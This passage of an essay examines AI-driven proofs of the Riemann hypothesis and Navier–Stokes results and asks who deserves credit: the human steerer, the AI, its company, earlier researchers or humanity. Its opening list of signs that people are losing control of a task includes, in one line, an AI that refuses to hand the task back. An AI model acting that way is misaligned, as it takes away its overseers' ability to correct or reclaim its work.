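- Nobody has done the task unaided in the past few years, or tested whether they could.
- The youngest people who know how to do it will retire before anyone could train replacements.
- Only another AI can find the AI's mistakes, and people approve nearly everything it proposes.
- Stopping the AI for a week would do more harm than most of the errors people want to prevent.
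- The company that owns the AI, or the AI itself, can refuse to hand the task back.

The fourth sign can appear without the others because the system is so fast. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose markets in which AI agents and human researchers would trade laboratory time, data and other scarce resources. They doubt that peer review and the other ways scientists now coordinate would be fast enough for such agents. They may be right, and such a market could make much better use of expensive equipment. But if thousands of laboratories came to plan their work through it, scientists who switched it off would have to rebuild their old arrangements, and experiments would spoil in the meantime.

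Keeping people able to take a task back from AI has a downside. Hospitals could have radiologists read one scan in twenty without AI, but if the AI finds more cancers, some patients would be diagnosed late as a result. It would be better for the radiologist to read the scan first and the AI to check it afterwards. Every patient would then still get the AI's help, the radiologist would stay in practice, and the hospital would learn how often the two disagree. But this would lose most of the time that AI saved radiologists in the Swedish screening trial. That may be acceptable for a sample of cancer screening scans, though probably not for all of them.

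Losing skill is less of a worry in mathematics than in tasks that can't wait while people relearn them, such as running hospitals, power grids and armies. If an AI stopped proving theorems tomorrow, nobody would die, and people could relearn how to do it from books, even if slowly.

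## Who deserves credit for a discovery made with AI?

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and in early December 2026 it still had not decided whether anyone should get the money. Levent Alpöge released the proof, but he says Claude found many of its most surprising steps, and both of them used mathematics that others had spent decades developing.

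Credit can mean praise, a name on a paper, money or a place in the history books. There are at least five candidates for it.

| Candidate | What would justify the claim | In the Riemann case |
|---|---|---|
| The person who steered | Skilled choices that helped the search succeed | Alpöge chose the approach |
| The AI | Finding the hard steps, and being able to deserve praise for it | Claude supplied tens of steps, but nobody knows whether it can deserve anything |
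| The company | Building the system and paying for its work | Anthropic built Claude, and Alpöge used an unreleased version |
| Earlier researchers | Ideas that the solution depends on | Sergei Stepanov published the argument that the proof adapts |
| Humanity | Having made the AI and the knowledge it learned from | Claude learned from centuries of human mathematics |

### How much did Alpöge do?

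Port writes in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that Alpöge led the work at first and set its strategy, and that Claude later suggested several crucial moves. The Lean organisations that certified the proof congratulated Alpöge "on this achievement". Singal quotes this line in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* but thinks Alpöge gave more of the credit to Claude.

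Economists have a standard way to divide a joint result, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Each contributor gets the average of what they would add on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined. If neither Alpöge nor Claude could have found the proof alone, each gets half. If Claude alone would have had a 40% chance of finding it, Alpöge alone had none, and together they were certain to succeed, Alpöge adds nothing if he joins first and 60 percentage points if he joins second. His share is therefore 30%, and Claude's is 70%.

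The 40% figure is invented. To replace it with a real one, someone would have to run the same version of Claude many times without Alpöge. Even then, Shapley's method would give credit to everything the proof needed, however little skill it took. If the proof needed Claude, Alpöge, Stepanov's argument and Anthropic's computers, each would get a quarter. If the electricity supplier were counted too, each would get a fifth. The method measures who made a difference, which is only part of what people mean by deserving credit.

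### The Clay prize

According to Business Standard, the institute's rules require a solution to appear in a qualifying mathematical outlet, face at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians. No journal had published a full readable account of Alpöge's proof by early December, so the two years had not begun. Even if a journal publishes it in early 2027, the institute could not award the prize before 2029.

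Port notes that the institute may give the money to one person or divide it, and that its rules do not mention AI. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that discussions were continuing. "We haven't decided," he said, in remarks reported by Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

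If the institute treats Claude as a tool, Alpöge is the obvious winner, since mathematicians have used computers in proofs for half a century. But one of the prize's stated purposes is to recognise mathematical achievement of historical magnitude. Gwen Bradford judges an achievement by how competently a person brought about a result and how difficult it was to do so. By that standard, Alpöge's achievement was directing the search, and he may not deserve credit for the rest of the proof's greatness. The institute could pay him and describe Claude's part in the citation. That seems better than withholding the money, because he made a real contribution and no other person has a clearly stronger claim.

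The only Millennium Prize awarded so far led to a dispute over credit, though no AI was involved. Grigori Perelman won it for proving the Poincaré conjecture. In 2010 he turned down the $1 million because the Clay Mathematics Institute had not also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered essential to the proof.

Perelman had only posted his papers online, and other mathematicians wrote the detailed accounts that convinced the field. Two of them, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, presented theirs in 2006 as a complete proof, then changed the title to credit Hamilton and Perelman. The people now explaining Claude's proof are in a similar position. Mathematicians have no established way to reward anyone for digesting other people's work, as Chu (2026) complains in *We are materially and tactically in a bad position*. Yet under the Clay rules, someone has to do that work before anyone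 can receive the prize.

### Who opened the way to Navier–Stokes?

Years before AI produced a Navier–Stokes result, Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a new strategy for such problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combined infinitely many layers of fluid motion, each well behaved on its own, into one that breaks down. By 2023, they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. But their method needed an irregular outside force, and the prize problem allows only a smooth one.

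OpenAI's agents appear to have overcome this obstacle for Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster overcame it for Euler. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also names Fan Zheng and describes OpenAI's strategy as closely related to the one these three mathematicians had suggested.

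Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, if a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior", the institute may mention the earlier work in the citation or include its author in the award. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes this rule and imagines the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa because the institute can't give it to an AI.

They would be popular winners, but the rule is about including earlier researchers in an award, which suggests that somebody else has to win first. OpenAI writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it does not intend to claim the prize. If Alpöge and Buckmaster's November result, which needs no outside force, is correct, the institute may have other winners to consider.

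### What OpenAI could not rule out

Buckmaster and Alpöge worked on fluid equations for about a year with several AI systems, including OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster says they put their drafts into Codex throughout. When he learned that OpenAI had a Navier–Stokes proof with a smooth outside force, an approach he thought hardly anyone else was taking, he asked whether its model had trained on those sessions. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI told him the model did not "look up" user data, but that the company did not immediately answer the question about training. Buckmaster has said he does not know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone.

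OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before they published it. It points out that it gave separate groups of agents every version of the prize problem, so some of them would have tried a smooth outside force anyway. Its result on the Euler equations also differs from the pair's in using no outside force. But in its September statement, OpenAI conceded that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this "unlikely".

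OpenAI later narrowed this concession after an investigation. Awan reports that the company found that nothing Buckmaster had entered into Codex in the previous two months could have affected the system, even through training. This denial is important because those months include August, when the pair had their breakthrough. But it doesn't cover the earlier part of their year of work, and it relies on a company's investigation of itself. Nobody has shown that OpenAI benefited from the private drafts, and outsiders have no good way to confirm that it didn't.

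Neither side disputes that a rumour about the pair's work prompted OpenAI's effort. The company says it realised only later whom the rumour was about. The rumour was false, as the pair had not solved a Millennium problem. Even a false rumour can be useful, because it gives a company a reason to spend millions of dollars on a problem that might otherwise look hopeless.

Accounts of the negotiations differ too. OpenAI says it offered to publish at the same time and to recognise the pair's priority in a joint announcement, because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster says one offer was for him alone to write the paper presenting OpenAI's proof, which he had not seen, and that OpenAI wanted Alpöge left out because he worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster refused. If his account is right, a rivalry between companies would have helped decide whose name went on the paper. OpenAI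 publicly recognises the pair's priority for their Euler result.

The mathematician Fournier-Facio made a similar complaint about OpenAI's publicity for a result on the soficity problem, which asks whether finite groups can approximate every infinite one. Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit earlier ideas properly in their paper, but that a "big PR machine" had other priorities. OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for the correctness of its results and would make small updates to the paper.

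### The achievement gap

Some of the credit for these discoveries may belong to nobody. Philosophers discuss responsibility gaps, where a machine causes harm and no person seems to deserve the blame. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm describe the reverse, an achievement gap, where a machine helps produce something valuable but the people involved do too little of the difficult work for it to count as their achievement.

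A doctor who identifies a rare disease after years of study has achieved something. If an AI identifies it and she only passes on the answer, the patient is just as well off, but she has achieved very little. Danaher and Nyholm worry about this mainly because achievement is part of what makes work meaningful. Society might not notice the loss, since it still gets the diagnosis.

A gap in credit can be partial. Alpöge's choice of strategy was an achievement, but proving the Riemann hypothesis by himself would have been a much greater one. The difference between the two is the gap, unless Claude can deserve credit for it. People can call one of Claude's ideas brilliant, as Go players did with some of AlphaGo's moves, but that is a judgment of the idea rather than of Claude. To deserve gratitude or a reward, Claude would probably have to be able to care about the result or about being praised,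 and there is no accepted test for either.

Supervising AI could also become difficult enough to count as an achievement in its own right. Conductors get credit for a performance without playing an instrument, but they understand the music, whereas Alpöge says he isn't an expert in some of the mathematics Claude used.

### More blame than credit

*Generative AI Entails a Credit–Blame Asymmetry* (2023), by Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues, argues that a person may deserve little credit for a good result from an AI and still deserve full blame for a bad one. Credit usually requires skill or effort, but carelessness is enough for blame. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. If the cases had been real, few people would have praised the lawyers for finding them.

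The 2023 paper makes a philosophical argument, and Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested part of it the following year. They asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore to judge somebody who had produced helpful or harmful content. The person had worked without AI, with a standard language model, or with a model personalised on their earlier writing. For helpful content, participants generally gave more credit to users of the personalised model than to users of the standard one. For harmful content, the type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people more for using either model than for using none.

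So people seem to give users more credit when an AI draws on their own past work, but don't blame them less when it doesn't. This fits the argument, although judgments about short invented cases may be a poor guide to how mathematicians treat a colleague.

The asymmetry between blame and praise also predates AI. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who started a profitable programme without caring how it affected the environment. People gave him 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the programme harmed the environment, but only 1.4 for praise when it helped. AI may widen this gap by reducing the effort people could be praised for.

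The wording of a news report can affect who gets the credit. In 2018, the auction house Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for more than $430,000. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues gave people a similar case and varied how they described the AI. Describing it as an agent rather than a tool made people hold the artist less responsible for the picture and the developers more responsible. Headlines such as "Claude proves the Riemann hypothesis" and "Alpöge proves the Riemann hypothesis using Claude" could therefore give readers different ideas of who did the work, even if the articles were identical.

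### Who can sign a paper?

Journals have mostly decided that an AI can't be an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires authors to make a substantial contribution to the work, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and accept accountability for all of it. In May 2023, it added that AI systems can't be authors because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy and integrity, and that authors must disclose how they used AI. *Nature* and its sister journals had adopted a similar policy that January.

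Anthropic's August paper on the zeta function breaks this convention by naming Claude as its author. This probably reflects who did the mathematics more accurately than a list of human authors would have. But it separates authorship from accountability, since a reader who finds a mistake can't hold Claude responsible.

Alpöge could probably meet the medical editors' test for authorship of the Riemann proof. Under that test, an accountable author must make sure that any question about the work is properly investigated and resolved, but doesn't need to know every answer. But meeting the test would not show how much he did. Mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically, which hides how much each contributed even when all of them are human.

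Many scientific journals already ask authors to say who designed a study, wrote the software or analysed the data. In Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates wants journals to require a clear explanation of what is new in a result, why it matters and what role AI played. Publishing the prompts would make such explanations much easier to check. Alpöge hasn't published his, and OpenAI says only that it offered to show Alpöge and Buckmaster the ones it used.

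### Inventors have to be people

Credit has legal consequences when a discovery can be patented, as a drug can but a theorem cannot. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, filed patent applications in many countries for a food container and a flashing light, naming his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be human, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about British law in 2023. South Africa granted Thaler a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not check whether applications meet the substantive legal requirements.

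These rulings did not decide how much a person must contribute to count as an inventor when using AI. In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office said that at least one person had to contribute significantly to each claimed invention, based on a test courts use for joint inventors. It replaced that guidance in November 2025. The new guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the traditional test of conception, which requires an inventor to have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in their own mind.

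| | Can an AI be named? | What must a person have done? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical journals | No | Contributed substantially, helped write or revise, approved the paper and accepted accountability |
| US patents | No | Conceived the complete invention |
| Clay prize | The rules do not mention AI | Solved the problem, or published an insight on which the solution crucially depends |

The patent test is hard to apply if an AI designs a molecule and a chemist only tests it. In a 1994 case about the HIV drug AZT, a US appeals court ruled that government scientists who tested the drug were not joint inventors on five of the six patents, because the drug company had already conceived the inventions. If testing doesn't make the chemist an inventor and the AI can't be one, the molecule may have no inventor and therefore no valid patent.

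A drug company has a reason to exaggerate its chemists' part in a discovery, and an AI company advertising a model has a reason to exaggerate the model's part. Neither company's account of the discovery is good evidence without records of the work.

### The Association for Human Mathematics

The Association for Human Mathematics objects to the way AI companies produce mathematics. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", it said the day after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October. It called the release a demonstration of power, not of scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. It also accused OpenAI of ignoring an advisory group that had asked AI companies not to test advanced mathematical problems on internal models.

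Its November statement, the *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), says that no human can reasonably take responsibility for Alpöge's proof or claim to understand it. It argues that the companies' way of producing proofs seems designed to excuse people from responsibility, and calls for democratic oversight of those companies.

*Rage Against the Machine* (2026), from the conservative American outlet PJ Media, calls the October statement arrogant. It argues that mathematicians study mathematics but don't own it, and that taxpayers fund them to get results. It also says that more than half of US mathematicians work for the federal government, but that figure probably leaves out most university mathematicians, whom official job statistics count as teachers. Enter.co reports that other researchers have accused the association of protecting its own profession.

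The critics are right that nobody needs permission to solve an open problem. Nobody asked Perelman to prove the Poincaré conjecture either. But Perelman posted three papers, not hundreds of manuscripts in one day, and the people who check OpenAI's results will get little credit for that work. The association also claimed in its statement on the Riemann proof that no mathematician can confirm the proof with full certainty, but the Lean community declared full confidence in it a day later. Alpöge has taken some responsibility for the proof by putting his name to it and apologising for the confusion he caused. The association's concern about who controls the AI does not depend on whether the proof is correct.

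### Are an AI's achievements humanity's?

The fact that people made Claude doesn't seem enough to make its achievements human achievements, since Einstein's parents made Einstein and nobody thinks they discovered relativity.

Parents who deliberately train a child have a better claim to credit. The Hungarian educator László Polgár decided before his daughters were born to raise them to be brilliant, and he taught all three chess. The youngest, Judit, became the strongest female player in history and beat Garry Kasparov in a rapid game in 2002. Her father deserves credit for raising and training a great player, but Judit deserves the credit for beating Kasparov.

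A teacher can share credit for a student's discovery by working on it. Córdoba deserves credit for the fluid strategy because he developed it with Martínez-Zoroa. He would deserve far less if he had only taught Martínez-Zoroa calculus. Likewise, the people who built Claude deserve credit for building a system that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is a different achievement from proving it.

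Builders have a stronger claim when they design an AI for one problem. In 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. They chose the problem and designed the system to solve it, using protein structures that other scientists had worked out over decades. Claude is a general-purpose system, so its builders did less to solve this particular problem, even though they trained it to be good at mathematics.

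These comparisons could be unfair to humanity, because Judit Polgár can claim her own victory and Claude may be unable to deserve anything. But a maker doesn't automatically get the credit when nobody else can claim it. If a dog digs up a Roman coin, its breeder hasn't made an archaeological discovery. Humanity may have made something whose results no one deserves full credit for, which is the achievement gap again.

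Humanity's better claim to credit comes from the mathematics that Claude learned, which Stepanov and thousands of others developed to advance the subject. Yet Andrew Wiles also relied on centuries of mathematics when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and people still credit him with the proof. If inherited knowledge made a result humanity's, nearly every discovery would be humanity's to the same degree, whoever or whatever took the final steps.

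People can still be proud that humans built a machine capable of this, though most of them had no say in building it, and the public had no access to the versions that produced the year's most famous results. The European Mathematical Society celebrated OpenAI's result but called such restricted access a major problem. Anyone can still use the theorem itself without paying Alpöge, Anthropic or anybody else.
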